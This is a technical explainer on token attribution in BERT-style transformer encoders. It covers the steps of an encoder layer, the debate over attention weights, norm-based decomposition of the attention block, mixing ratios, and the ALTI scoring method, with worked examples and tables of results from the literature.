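# Token attribution through whole transformer encoder layers

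## What an encoder layer does to a token, and what attribution asks

Token attribution helps explain what a language model does with a text by scoring how much each input token (roughly, each word) contributed to something the model computed, which may be an internal representation or the final prediction. Researchers developed many of the methods on transformer encoders, neural networks that take in a whole text at once and pass it through a stack of similarly built layers, ending with one vector per token. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known encoder, and most attribution studies use it or a close relative. Encoders are still useful where speed matters because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, they turn a text into class probabilities in a single forward pass.

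Attribution tries to identify which words a prediction came from. This is difficult because a token's vector goes through six operations in every layer, and the smaller of the two original BERT models has twelve layers. One of the operations blends vectors from different positions, so after a few layers no vector represents a single word.

### From words to vectors

BERT first splits a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into pieces. It puts a special token, [CLS], before the text and a separator, [SEP], after each passage. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "a deep and meaningful film." from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The example has eight positions, including the full stop and the two special tokens. After training on the task, BERT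 correctly classifies it as positive.

Each token enters the network as an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers ($d$ is 768 in BERT-base, the smaller model). The embedding is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, its position and the passage it belongs to.

The [CLS] token doesn't represent a word. As *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) points out, its place in the sequence has no meaning either, but BERT's decision in a classification task depends on the output at that position. The classifier multiplies the final [CLS] vector by a small weight matrix and turns the result into class probabilities with a softmax, which makes the numbers positive and scales them to sum to one. It doesn't use the other seven final vectors, so "meaningful" can influence the classification only if some layer moves information from its position towards [CLS], directly or through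 other words.

### One layer, step by step

The vector at position $i$ is $x_i$ as it enters a layer and $y_i$ as it leaves, and $n$ is the number of positions. All vectors are row vectors. When layers need to be distinguished, $x_i^{0}$ is the embedding and $x_i^{\ell}$ is the output of layer $\ell$. The equations below for the first half of the layer follow *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021), and those for the second half follow *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023).

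*Attention* comes first. BERT-base has $H = 12$ attention heads per layer, which work in parallel, each in a smaller space of $d_h = 64$ dimensions. A head compares a "query" made from $x_i$ with a "key" made from every $x_j$, and a softmax turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one over $j$:

$$\alpha_{ij}^{h}=\operatorname{softmax}_{j}\left(\frac{(x_iW_Q^{h}+b_Q^{h})(x_jW_K^{h}+b_K^{h})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

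The weight $\alpha_{ij}^{h}$ is the attention weight. The head also passes each $x_j$ through a linear transformation $f^h$ of its own, and the output of attention is the weighted sum over all positions and heads:

$$a_i=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}^{h}\,f^{h}(x_j)+b_O,\qquad f^{h}(x)=(xW_V^{h}+b_V^{h})\,W_O^{h}$$

Next, the first *residual connection* adds the original vector back:

$$u_i=a_i+x_i$$

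The first *layer normalisation* then rescales the sum. It subtracts the mean $m(u_i)$ of the vector's own $d$ elements, divides by their standard deviation $s(u_i)$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma_1$ and shift $\beta_1$, element by element:

$$z_i=\mathrm{LN}_1(u_i)=\frac{u_i-m(u_i)}{s(u_i)}\odot\gamma_1+\beta_1$$

Before applying its learned scale and shift, layer normalization turns both $(0, 0, 4, 4)$ and $(0, 0, 8, 8)$ into $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$. This removes the overall size of $u_i$, so each term's influence depends on its size relative to the rest of the sum.

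The *feed-forward network* takes $z_i$ alone, expands it to 3,072 dimensions in BERT-base, applies a nonlinear activation function $g$ to each element and projects the result back:

$$t_i=g(z_iW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

A second residual connection and a second layer normalisation finish the layer:

$$v_i=t_i+z_i$$

$$y_i=\mathrm{LN}_2(v_i)=\frac{v_i-m(v_i)}{s(v_i)}\odot\gamma_2+\beta_2$$

The attention block covers the steps from $x_i$ to $z_i$, and the feed-forward block covers the steps from $z_i$ to $y_i$. This is the post-norm design, which normalises after each addition. Most newer models use the pre-norm design, which normalises before attention and before the feed-forward network.

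Only attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time, but it can still change which tokens a vector reflects, because $z_i$ already combines information from different tokens and a nonlinear function can strengthen one token's contribution and suppress another's. The block has the capacity to do this, since its two matrices hold about 4.7 million weights per layer in BERT-base, compared with about 2.4 million in the four attention matrices.

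### What attention weights leave out

The attention weights are the easiest of these quantities to visualize because they already form an $n \times n$ table of numbers between zero and one. They don't fully measure how much each token contributes to $a_i$, because the equation for $a_i$ multiplies each weight by a vector that may be long or short. This is one problem with reading the table as a map of which words matter to which, as many studies have done. Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.8 and "meaningful" a weight of 0.2, while the transformed vector $f^h(x_j)$ has length 0.1 for [SEP] and 2 for "meaningful". The products have lengths 0.08 and 0.4, so "meaningful" adds a vector five times as long with a quarter of the weight.

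BERT shows this pattern. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi et al., 2020) compared weights and vector lengths on 992 Wikipedia passages. For [SEP], the rank correlation between the two was −0.69, so larger weights tended to multiply shorter vectors. For ordinary tokens, it was −0.06. Earlier work had reported that [SEP] receives very large weights, yet changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions of masked words. Short vectors would explain both findings. A head may put its weight on [SEP] when there is little information to collect.

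The weights also leave out everything that happens after attention, beginning with the residual connection. Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) measured how much of a position's new representation comes from other positions. For BERT-base, the average was 97.1 per cent when calculated from attention weights alone, but 18.8 per cent when the calculation included vector lengths, the residual connection and the first normalisation. The block therefore mostly preserves what was already at each position, although the raw weights make it look as if it does almost nothing but mix words together.

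Attention weights are also harder to interpret in deeper layers. The weight $\alpha_{ij}^{h}$ applies to the vector at position $j$, which above the first layer already contains information from other words. A large weight on "film" in layer 9 may therefore reflect information from "meaningful" that an earlier layer added to that position.

Researchers had disputed whether attention explains predictions since 2019, though mostly by studying recurrent networks rather than transformers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent classifiers, which read a text word by word, with a single attention mechanism on top. On film reviews, the attention weights agreed only modestly with gradient-based importance scores (a rank correlation of about 0.4). For one negative review, an alternative set of weights that favoured "was" over "waste" left the output unchanged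 at 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the weights cannot be detached from the trained parts that compute them, and that attention offers *an* explanation, though not necessarily the only one. They trained complete models to produce weights that differed from the ordinary ones, then used each set to guide a simpler classifier that saw each word in isolation. On IMDb film reviews, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.905 with the ordinary weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the altered weights, so the learned weights were far from arbitrary. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the debate had overlooked an obvious answer. They argued that a developer who wants to know which input words mattered should use a method that covers the whole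 path from input to output, because attention weights describe only one point on it. This objection applies more strongly to BERT-base, which has 144 attention heads, than to the networks in the original dispute.

### The terms of attribution

Attribution through whole layers traces where these vectors came from. *Local attribution* scores how much each position entering a single layer contributes to each position leaving it. In the film review, a local score might be how much the vector at "deep" contributed to the new vector at "film" in layer 5. *Global attribution* scores how much each original token contributes, through all the layers in between, to a late representation or the prediction. For example, a global score might be how much the word "meaningful" contributed to the final [CLS] vector and so to the verdict "positive". Both kinds of score fit in an $n \times n$ matrix, with a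 row for each output position and a column for each source. For a classifier, the relevant row of the last global matrix is the one for [CLS].

Many of the methods do not begin with scores. They begin by splitting a vector into *contribution vectors*, one for each source:

$$y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}y_{i\leftarrow j}+b$$

Here $y_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the part of $y_i$ that the method assigns to position $j$, and $b$ collects any bias terms that it doesn't assign to a position. If $i$ is "film" and $j$ is "deep", $y_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the part of the new "film" vector that the method assigns to the vector at "deep". The arrow has the same meaning for other quantities in the layer, such as $a_{i\leftarrow j}$ and $z_{i\leftarrow j}$. For global attribution, $x^{\ell}_{i\leftarrow k}$ is the part of the vector leaving layer $\ell$ at position $i$ that the method assigns to original token $k$.

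*Completeness* means that the contributions add up exactly to the quantity being explained. If the model gives the review a probability of 0.98 of being positive and gives a blank input 0.50, complete scores for the eight tokens sum to 0.48. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it doesn't determine how to divide the total among the tokens. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs rise from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. The paper's own method credits the whole rise to the first input, while a method from cost-sharing theory credits each input with half. Both are complete, and the paper concedes that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

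*Faithfulness* is how well an attribution reflects what the model relied on. A map of the review that highlights "meaningful" will look sensible to any reader, but it is unfaithful if the model based its verdict on the full stop. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) regard faithfulness as a shared but incompletely specified requirement that different tests fill in differently.

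### The yardsticks

Nobody has a record of what a model "really" relied on, so researchers compare attributions with other attributions or with the effects of removing words. The cheapest comparison uses gradients. Let $F_c$ be the model's score for class $c$. Its gradient with respect to a token's embedding measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in that embedding. *Gradient times input* multiplies this by the embedding itself:

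$$S_i=\left\lVert\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial x_i^{0}}\odot x_i^{0}\right\rVert_2$$

Modarressi and colleagues use this version. Other work sums the elements of the product instead of taking its length, which keeps the sign. To a first approximation, the signed sum is the change in output from setting the input to zero, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain for the method in general in *Not Just A Black Box*.

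A first approximation can be badly off. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $F(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives no credit to the only input there is. Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

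$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i^{0}-x'_i)\cdot\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F_c\big(x'+\lambda(x^{0}-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\lambda$$

In the example, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 along half the path and 0 along the other half. The attribution is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. For nearly any differentiable network, the scores add up to $F_c(x^0)-F_c(x')$, a property called completeness. For text, the baseline is usually a set of zero vectors or a row of mask tokens. Several sets of axioms single out this method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each set fixes the path and the class of permitted methods beforehand.

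Researchers usually compare a new attribution with gradient saliency by the order of the tokens, ignoring the sizes of the scores. *Spearman's rank correlation* is 1 when two methods rank the tokens identically, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If two methods rank four words identically except for swapping the top two, the correlation is 0.8. A high correlation with gradient saliency means the new attribution is faithful only to the extent that the gradients are.

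*Erasure tests* go back to the model. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, disturbed regions of an image in order of their supposed relevance and measured how far the classifier's score fell. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, adapted the idea to text. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full input, and $R$ the set of tokens that an attribution ranks highest. Then

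$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after deleting the top tokens, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those tokens, so lower is better, despite the name. If the review scores 0.98 in full, 0.60 without "deep" and "meaningful", and 0.95 with only those two words, comprehensiveness is 0.38 and sufficiency is 0.03.

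Both depend on how many tokens go into $R$. *AOPC*, the area over the perturbation curve, averages over several cut-offs, in ERASER the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\big[p(x)-p(x\setminus R_k)\big]$$

$B$ is the set of cut-offs, and the term for $k=0$, with nothing deleted, is zero. If the five deletions lower the probability by 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.53, the AOPC for comprehensiveness is 0.90/6, or 0.15. The AOPC for sufficiency is computed by keeping $R_k$ instead of deleting it.

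DeYoung and colleagues tested a BERT-based classifier on longer film reviews. Ranking tokens by attention gave a comprehensiveness of 0.129, ranking them by gradient gave 0.142, and a random order gave 0.058. Attention scored better on sufficiency, with 0.097 against 0.112 for the gradient (lower is better). Attention also agreed best with the passages that human annotators had marked, which is evidence only of plausibility. Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, so the disagreement between these two erasure measures is not peculiar to this dataset.

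## Splitting the attention block into contributions from each token

Norm-based analysis rewrites the output of the attention block as a sum of vectors, one per token, and measures the length of each. Kobayashi and colleagues introduced it for attention alone in 2020 and extended it in 2021 to the residual connection and layer normalisation that follow. It needs only an ordinary forward pass. The split is exact because, once the attention weights and the standard deviation in the layer normalisation are fixed at their observed values, every remaining step in the block can be applied to each token's vector separately and the results added.

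### Attention and the residual connection

The attention output at position $i$ is a sum over positions and heads. Grouping the terms by source gives each token its contribution vector:

$$a_{i\leftarrow j}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha_{ij}^{h}\,f^{h}(x_j),\qquad a_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_{i\leftarrow j}+b_O$$

If $i$ is "film" and $j$ is "deep", $a_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the sum of the vectors that all twelve heads carry from "deep" to "film". This sum is taken before anything is measured, so opposite vectors from two heads cancel out.

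The residual connection adds $x_i$, which belongs to position $i$ alone, so it goes into that token's own share:

$$u_{i\leftarrow j}=\begin{cases}a_{i\leftarrow j} & j\neq i\\ a_{i\leftarrow i}+x_i & j=i\end{cases}$$

A token therefore reaches its own new vector by two routes, the attention it pays to itself and the residual connection.

### Layer normalisation

Normalisation looks harder to split. Subtracting the mean is easy to split, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but standard deviations don't add up this way. For example, the vectors $(6,0,0)$ and $(0,3,0)$ have standard deviations of 2.83 and 1.41, but their sum, $(6,3,0)$, has a standard deviation of 2.45.

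The solution is to calculate the standard deviation once, from the complete vector $u_i$, and divide every part by that same number:

$$g_i(v)=\frac{v-m(v)}{s(u_i)}\odot\gamma_1,\qquad z_{i\leftarrow j}=g_i(u_{i\leftarrow j})$$

$$z_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}z_{i\leftarrow j}+g_i(b_O)+\beta_1$$

Kobayashi and colleagues call this the "distributive law" of layer normalisation. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, write the same step as multiplication by a fixed matrix, which subtracts the mean and applies the learned scale, followed by division by the observed standard deviation. Their version shows that the only difficulty is the standard deviation, which is a single number per position.

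A three-dimensional example shows the calculation. Suppose that the token's own share before normalisation is $(6,0,0)$ and that all the other tokens together, the context, contribute $(0,3,0)$. The learned scale is 1 and the biases are 0. The full vector $(6,3,0)$ has mean 3 and standard deviation $\sqrt{6}\approx 2.45$, so the block's output is $(1.22,\,0,\,-1.22)$. The two shares become

$$\frac{(6,0,0)-2}{2.45}=(1.63,\,-0.82,\,-0.82),\qquad \frac{(0,3,0)-1}{2.45}=(-0.41,\,0.82,\,-0.41)$$

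and they add up to the output. Their lengths are 2 and 1.

The mixing ratio compares these lengths. It is the length of the context's contribution divided by the sum of the two lengths:

$$r_i=\frac{\big\lVert\sum_{j\neq i}z_{i\leftarrow j}\big\rVert}{\big\lVert\sum_{j\neq i}z_{i\leftarrow j}\big\rVert+\lVert z_{i\leftarrow i}\rVert}$$

In the example, the ratio is 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3. It was also 1/3 before normalisation, when the lengths were 6 and 3, but a learned scale can change it. With a scale of $(2,1,1)$, which doubles the first element, the lengths become 3.46 and 1.22. The ratio falls to 0.26 because the scale stretches the direction in which the token's own share is large.

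The numerator is the length of the sum of the context tokens' contributions. If "deep" contributes $(0,3,0)$ to "film" and the full stop contributes $(0,-3,0)$, the two cancel and the numerator is zero. The ratio therefore measures the net effect of the context on a position, and it can be low when several tokens' contributions point in different directions.

### Where the biases go

Attention has a value bias $b_V^h$ in every head and an output bias $b_O$, and neither depends on the input. In their 2020 and 2021 papers, Kobayashi and colleagues keep the value bias inside $f^h(x_j)$, so each token receives a portion of it equal to its attention weight. A token with a weight of 0.8 gets four fifths of that head's value bias, whatever the token is. Because the weights in a head sum to one, the portions always add up to the same constant vector. In 2023 Kobayashi and colleagues took this constant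 out of the tokens' shares and put it with $b_O$ in a separate term:

$$b^{\text{attn}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}b_V^{h}W_O^{h}+b_O$$

This term also goes through $g_i$, so its size after normalisation still varies from position to position. The shift $\beta_1$ joins it afterwards.

Both arrangements are complete, but they give the tokens different shares. The first gives more to the context, because on average nearly all of a position's attention weight in BERT-base goes to other positions, and most of the value bias goes with it. The 2021 measurements use the first arrangement and leave out $\beta_1$, on the grounds that it neither mixes nor preserves anything.

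The biases have a sizeable effect over a whole network. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) splits BERT's vectors by component instead of by token, into the input embedding, the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs and a term for all the biases and mean shifts. The last term, measured by its projection onto the full vector, accounts for up to 23 per cent of BERT's final output and is the largest of the four in layer 11. A map that shows only token contributions omits this term.

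### Frequent tokens have short vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues first used the split to find out how much the length of $f^h(x_j)$ matters when the attention weights are already known. In BERT-base, they found that this length typically varies by about 22 per cent around its average within a head. In the most variable head, it ranges from 0.96 to 12.66.

More common words tend to have shorter vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by their frequency in BERT's training data, from most to least common, and found a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and average vector length. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words mainly through the vectors and hardly at all through the weights. The extreme cases are [SEP], [CLS], full stops and commas, which are frequent and receive large weights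 but generally contribute little. Weight and vector length are negatively correlated for [SEP], and more weakly so for [CLS] (−0.34) and the punctuation marks (−0.25).

Kobayashi and colleagues tested attention weights and weighted vectors against an external reference alignment, using a German-to-English translation model. They matched each English word to the German word with either the largest attention weight or the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent with weights and 25.0 per cent with vectors. Averaged over layers, it was 68.5 and 60.4 per cent. Agreement with a reference alignment is strictly evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness, but a translation model has good reason to use the corresponding word.

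Later work found the same pattern in much larger text-generating models, where the first token often receives most of the attention and is called an "attention sink". *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that in Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, the start token has a far smaller value vector than any meaningful token, with delimiters in between. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the sink's value vector is a tenth to a third of the typical length in the same head, across models of different designs and sizes.

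Some sinks do affect the output, which is a good reason to measure the vectors instead of assuming that sinks are harmless. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined models that take both images and text. In most of them, removing the contribution of heavily attended image tokens barely changes the direction of the attention output (the cosine between the outputs before and after is at least 0.98). But in Gemma-4 such tokens have value vectors of ordinary size, and the same pattern of attention does affect the output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) points out that a short vector can also have an effect through its direction, which can't be seen from its length alone. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the sink's value vector points against those of meaningful tokens, and setting it to zero changed the direction of the output in heads where that output is small.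 The paper concludes that sinks actively suppress information.

### How much the attention block mixes

The 2021 study applied the split to the whole attention block in 32 masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. They were BERT models of several sizes, 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random seeds, and two sizes of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a revised training procedure. The texts came from four datasets: the 992 Wikipedia passages from the 2020 study, 872 sentences from SST-2, 1,000 examples from MNLI (sentence pairs from ten genres) and 1,000 news sentences from CoNLL-2003. For every token in every layer, Kobayashi and colleagues calculated the mixing ratio in five ways, each taking a different amount of the block into account. These are the averages on Wikipedia, in per cent:

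| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Weights, with the residual assumed equal to attention | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Weights, vector lengths and the measured residual | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| The same, with layer normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

The third row uses the assumption behind rollout, a method for combining layers, that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. This halves the first row, so the result can never exceed 50 per cent. The fourth row uses their measured contributions instead, and the mixing falls by more than half from the third row. The vector from the residual connection is much longer than the one that attention adds to it.

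Kobayashi and colleagues trace this partly to the cancellation between weights and vector lengths and partly to the value and output matrices, which tend to shrink what passes through them. To estimate the shrinkage they treated all heads as having the same weights and the input as random noise. For a combined transformation with singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$, the factor by which it stretches or shrinks a typical vector is then about

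$$\frac{\lVert f(x)\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_d^2}{d}}$$

The average over BERT-base's layers is 0.88. Layer normalisation lowers the mixing ratio a little further, because its learned scale favours the residual vector, as the scale of $(2,1,1)$ did in the example.

The final figure for BERT-base hardly depends on the text. It is 18.5 per cent on SST-2, 18.3 on MNLI and 18.6 on the news sentences. Across the 25 random seeds the mean is 17.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Model size matters more:

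| Model | Layers | Mixing ratio (per cent) | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 37.3 | 1.86 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 26.4 | 1.24 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 27.2 | 1.31 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 18.7 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 18.8 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 14.9 | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 16.2 | 1.30 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 19.7 | 0.94 |

BERT models with fewer layers generally mix more in each layer, and the stretch factor follows the same order. RoBERTa breaks both patterns. Its larger version mixes more than RoBERTa-base, which has a low mixing ratio even though its matrices stretch vectors on average. Matrices that shrink vectors therefore can't fully explain low mixing ratios.

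The mixing ratio also varies widely around these averages, from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent across single positions in BERT-base. Earlier layers mix more than later ones, except at masked words, where the ratio is 19 to 30 per cent in the middle and later layers, compared with 15 to 20 per cent overall. One would expect this if BERT uses context to predict masked words. At [CLS], the position a classifier reads, mixing is highest in the last or second-to-last layer of BERT-base and the smaller BERT models, but in the first layer of BERT-large and both RoBERTa models.

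Common words take in more context than rare ones in BERT-base (a correlation of −0.54 between frequency rank and mixing ratio) and in BERT-large (−0.71). Kobayashi and colleagues compare this to older methods of summarising text, which give common words less weight. The relationship disappears in BERT-medium and reverses in the three smallest models, so it isn't a general property of the architecture.

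A low ratio makes sense given how these models learn. BERT's training selects 15 per cent of tokens for prediction and leaves some of those unchanged, so at most positions the network does best to keep the word that is already there. The low ratio may also explain why other researchers could remove or flatten the attention patterns of many heads with little loss of performance, because the rest of the block was already reducing their effect.

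### A low ratio in one layer is compatible with much context overall

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that these figures are not evidence that BERT does little mixing between tokens. The ratio counts everything that arrives through the residual connection as preserved, but above the first layer, the residual vector already contains context from the layers below. If layer 3 mixes information from "deep" into the vector at "film" and layer 4 passes that vector on unchanged, layer 4 has a mixing ratio of zero even though its output at "film" contains information from "deep".

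Suppose each layer replaces 18.8 per cent of a position's vector with material from elsewhere, and none of the original returns. After twelve layers, $0.812^{12}$, or about 8 per cent, of the original would be left. The same calculation, using each model's own mixing rate, gives 39 per cent for the two layers of BERT-tiny and 2 per cent for the 24 layers of BERT-large, so BERT-large, which mixes least per layer, would mix most in total. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because vector lengths don't combine as neatly as percentages and the calculation ignores the feed-forward blocks.

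Under this objection, the measurements are still valid as local attribution but can't be treated as global attribution. There is other evidence that words keep much of their identity as they pass through the layers. *On Identifiability in Transformers* found that the original token can be predicted well from its internal vector, especially in the lower layers. This result is compatible with the objection, because a vector can carry a lot of context and still identify the word it started from.

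### Exact as algebra, inexact as prediction

For any input, the contribution vectors and the bias terms add up to the block's output, apart from rounding error. This property is called completeness. Mickus and colleagues checked the corresponding sum for BERT's full embeddings and found that it matched the actual vectors to within $10^{-7}$.

The split treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as frozen quantities, meaning that it holds them fixed even though they depend on the input. Removing a token can change these values, so it does not generally subtract just that token's contribution vector from the output. Mickus and colleagues give the same warning about their own terms, which are not independent because each term's scaling depends on the size of the others.

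The earlier example shows the effect of the standard deviation alone. Subtracting the context's contribution from the output leaves $(1.63,\,-0.82,\,-0.82)$. If we instead set the context's share to zero before normalisation, the block receives $(6,0,0)$, whose standard deviation is 2.83 instead of 2.45, and returns $(1.41,\,-0.71,\,-0.71)$. The error has length 0.27, about 30 per cent of the true change in the output.

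The error can be large relative to the true change even when the contribution is small. If the context's share is only $(0,\,0.3,\,0)$, the error is much smaller in absolute terms but grows to 55 per cent of the true change. Removing a small vector generally shifts the standard deviation in proportion to the vector's size, so the error shrinks no faster than the true change. This part of the error becomes negligible for small contributions only when the removed vector, after subtracting its mean, is at right angles to the rest.

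In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the same kind of error in GPT-2 Small, a model that predicts the next word. They estimated how much each attention head contributes directly to the score of the correct word with the final normalisation frozen, then compared this with the true effect, found by subtracting the head's output and recalculating the normalisation. Across 1,000 sequences, the frozen estimates missed the true effects by 49 per cent of the average effect size. The error was zero in a version of the model fine-tuned to work with fixed scaling in place of layer normalisation, and 58 per cent in a version with ordinary fine-tuning. The experiment isolates the cause of the error because only the normalisation was frozen. But it tested attention heads in a pre-norm model, so the 49 per cent figure can't be applied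 to tokens in BERT.

The rescaling can also hide the importance of what was removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that removing an attention head can change the final scaling factor in a way that partly makes up for the loss. If the remaining vector has a smaller standard deviation, normalisation enlarges everything that is left.

Changing an input word changes the attention weights as well as the scale because, as Mohebbi and colleagues point out, a different input vector produces a different query and key. If "meaningful" becomes "dull", its contribution to "film" changes, and the weights on every other word in the sum for "film" may change too, because the weights in each head have to sum to one. The contribution vector for "meaningful" describes its part in the sum that BERT computed for this review, not what BERT would have computed for a different one.

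## Turning one layer's contributions into scores by length, distance or removal

In BERT-base, the contribution vector for each pair of positions has 768 numbers, but a map has only one number per pair. As that number, researchers have used the vector's length, its distance from the block's output, or the change in the layer's output when the token's vector is removed. These scores can differ widely. In the earlier three-dimensional example, a token's own share of the output was $(1.63,\,-0.82,\,-0.82)$ and the context's share was $(-0.41,\,0.82,\,-0.41)$. The context gets from none to about 95 per cent of the credit, depending on the score.

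### Length ignores direction

Kobayashi and colleagues use the ordinary length of the vector, or L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared elements:

$$c_{ij}=\lVert z_{i\leftarrow j}\rVert_2$$

In the example, the lengths are 2 and 1, so the context gets 1/3. The two vectors add up to the full output, but they partly cancel, so its length is 1.73 rather than 3.

Ferrando and colleagues make two objections to this score. The first is that it ignores direction, so a contribution that points the same way as the output scores the same as an equally long one that points the opposite way. They link this to anisotropy, the tendency of a transformer's internal vectors to point in similar directions whatever the token. On 500 sentences from SST-2, they found that the contribution vectors are less anisotropic than the block's outputs and point in almost random directions in the first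 layers. With so much variation, a long vector may add little in the direction of the output. *Contribution Weights* reports a similar spread in Llama-3.1-8B, where the cosine between a token's value vector and the attention output averages about 0.012, close to the value of 0 for perpendicular vectors.

Their other objection concerns outlier dimensions, a few positions in the vector where a model produces disproportionately large values. The L2 norm squares each element, so these values can dominate the result. If 767 of a vector's elements have size 0.1 and one has size 5, that one element makes up 77 per cent of the sum of squares but only 6 per cent of the sum of absolute values. Two tokens could get very different scores because of one dimension, even if their vectors have similar values everywhere else.

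### ALTI scores closeness to the output

ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) is Ferrando and colleagues' answer to both problems. It starts from the same contribution vectors but measures how far each one lies from the block's output. It uses the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between elements without squaring them:

$$d_{ij}=\lVert z_i-z_{i\leftarrow j}\rVert_1$$

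ALTI then subtracts this distance from the output's own L1 length, replaces negative results with zero and scales each row to sum to one:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert z_i\rVert_1-d_{ij}\big)}{\sum_{k}\max\big(0,\ \lVert z_i\rVert_1-d_{ik}\big)}$$

The vector $z_i-z_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the output without the contribution of $j$. Before scaling, the score is how much shorter the output becomes when that contribution is subtracted. If the output stays the same length or becomes longer, the score is zero.

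In the example, the output $(1.22,\,0,\,-1.22)$ has an L1 length of 2.45. The token's own share is 1.63 away from the output, so its score is $2.45 - 1.63 = 0.82$. The context's share is 3.27 away, which is more than the output's length, so its score is zero. ALTI therefore gives the token itself all the credit, whereas scoring by length gave a third of it to the context.

The context gets nothing because its vector is at right angles to the output. If the distance were L2 instead of L1, this would happen to every such vector, since a contribution $c$ to an output $z$ would earn credit only when

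$$\lVert z-c\rVert_2<\lVert z\rVert_2\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\lVert c\rVert_2^2<2\,c\cdot z$$

The rule is looser with L1 distance. The vectors $(3,-1,-2)$ and $(0.1,-0.5,0.4)$ are at right angles, but subtracting the second from the first reduces its L1 length from 6 to 5.8, so the contribution gets a little credit.

The condition also gives no credit to a vector that points exactly along the output but is more than twice as long, because it overshoots. This could happen if one token contributed three times the final output and others cancelled two thirds of that. ALTI would then give a score of zero to the token responsible for the output's direction, which is hard to defend.

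Ferrando and colleagues compared the scores on fine-tuned classifiers by comprehensiveness, where higher is better. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT, and the sentences came from SST-2:

| Score for each layer | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.134 | 0.168 | 0.157 |
| ALTI with L2 distance | 0.300 | 0.230 | 0.292 |
| ALTI with L1 distance | 0.317 | 0.269 | 0.332 |

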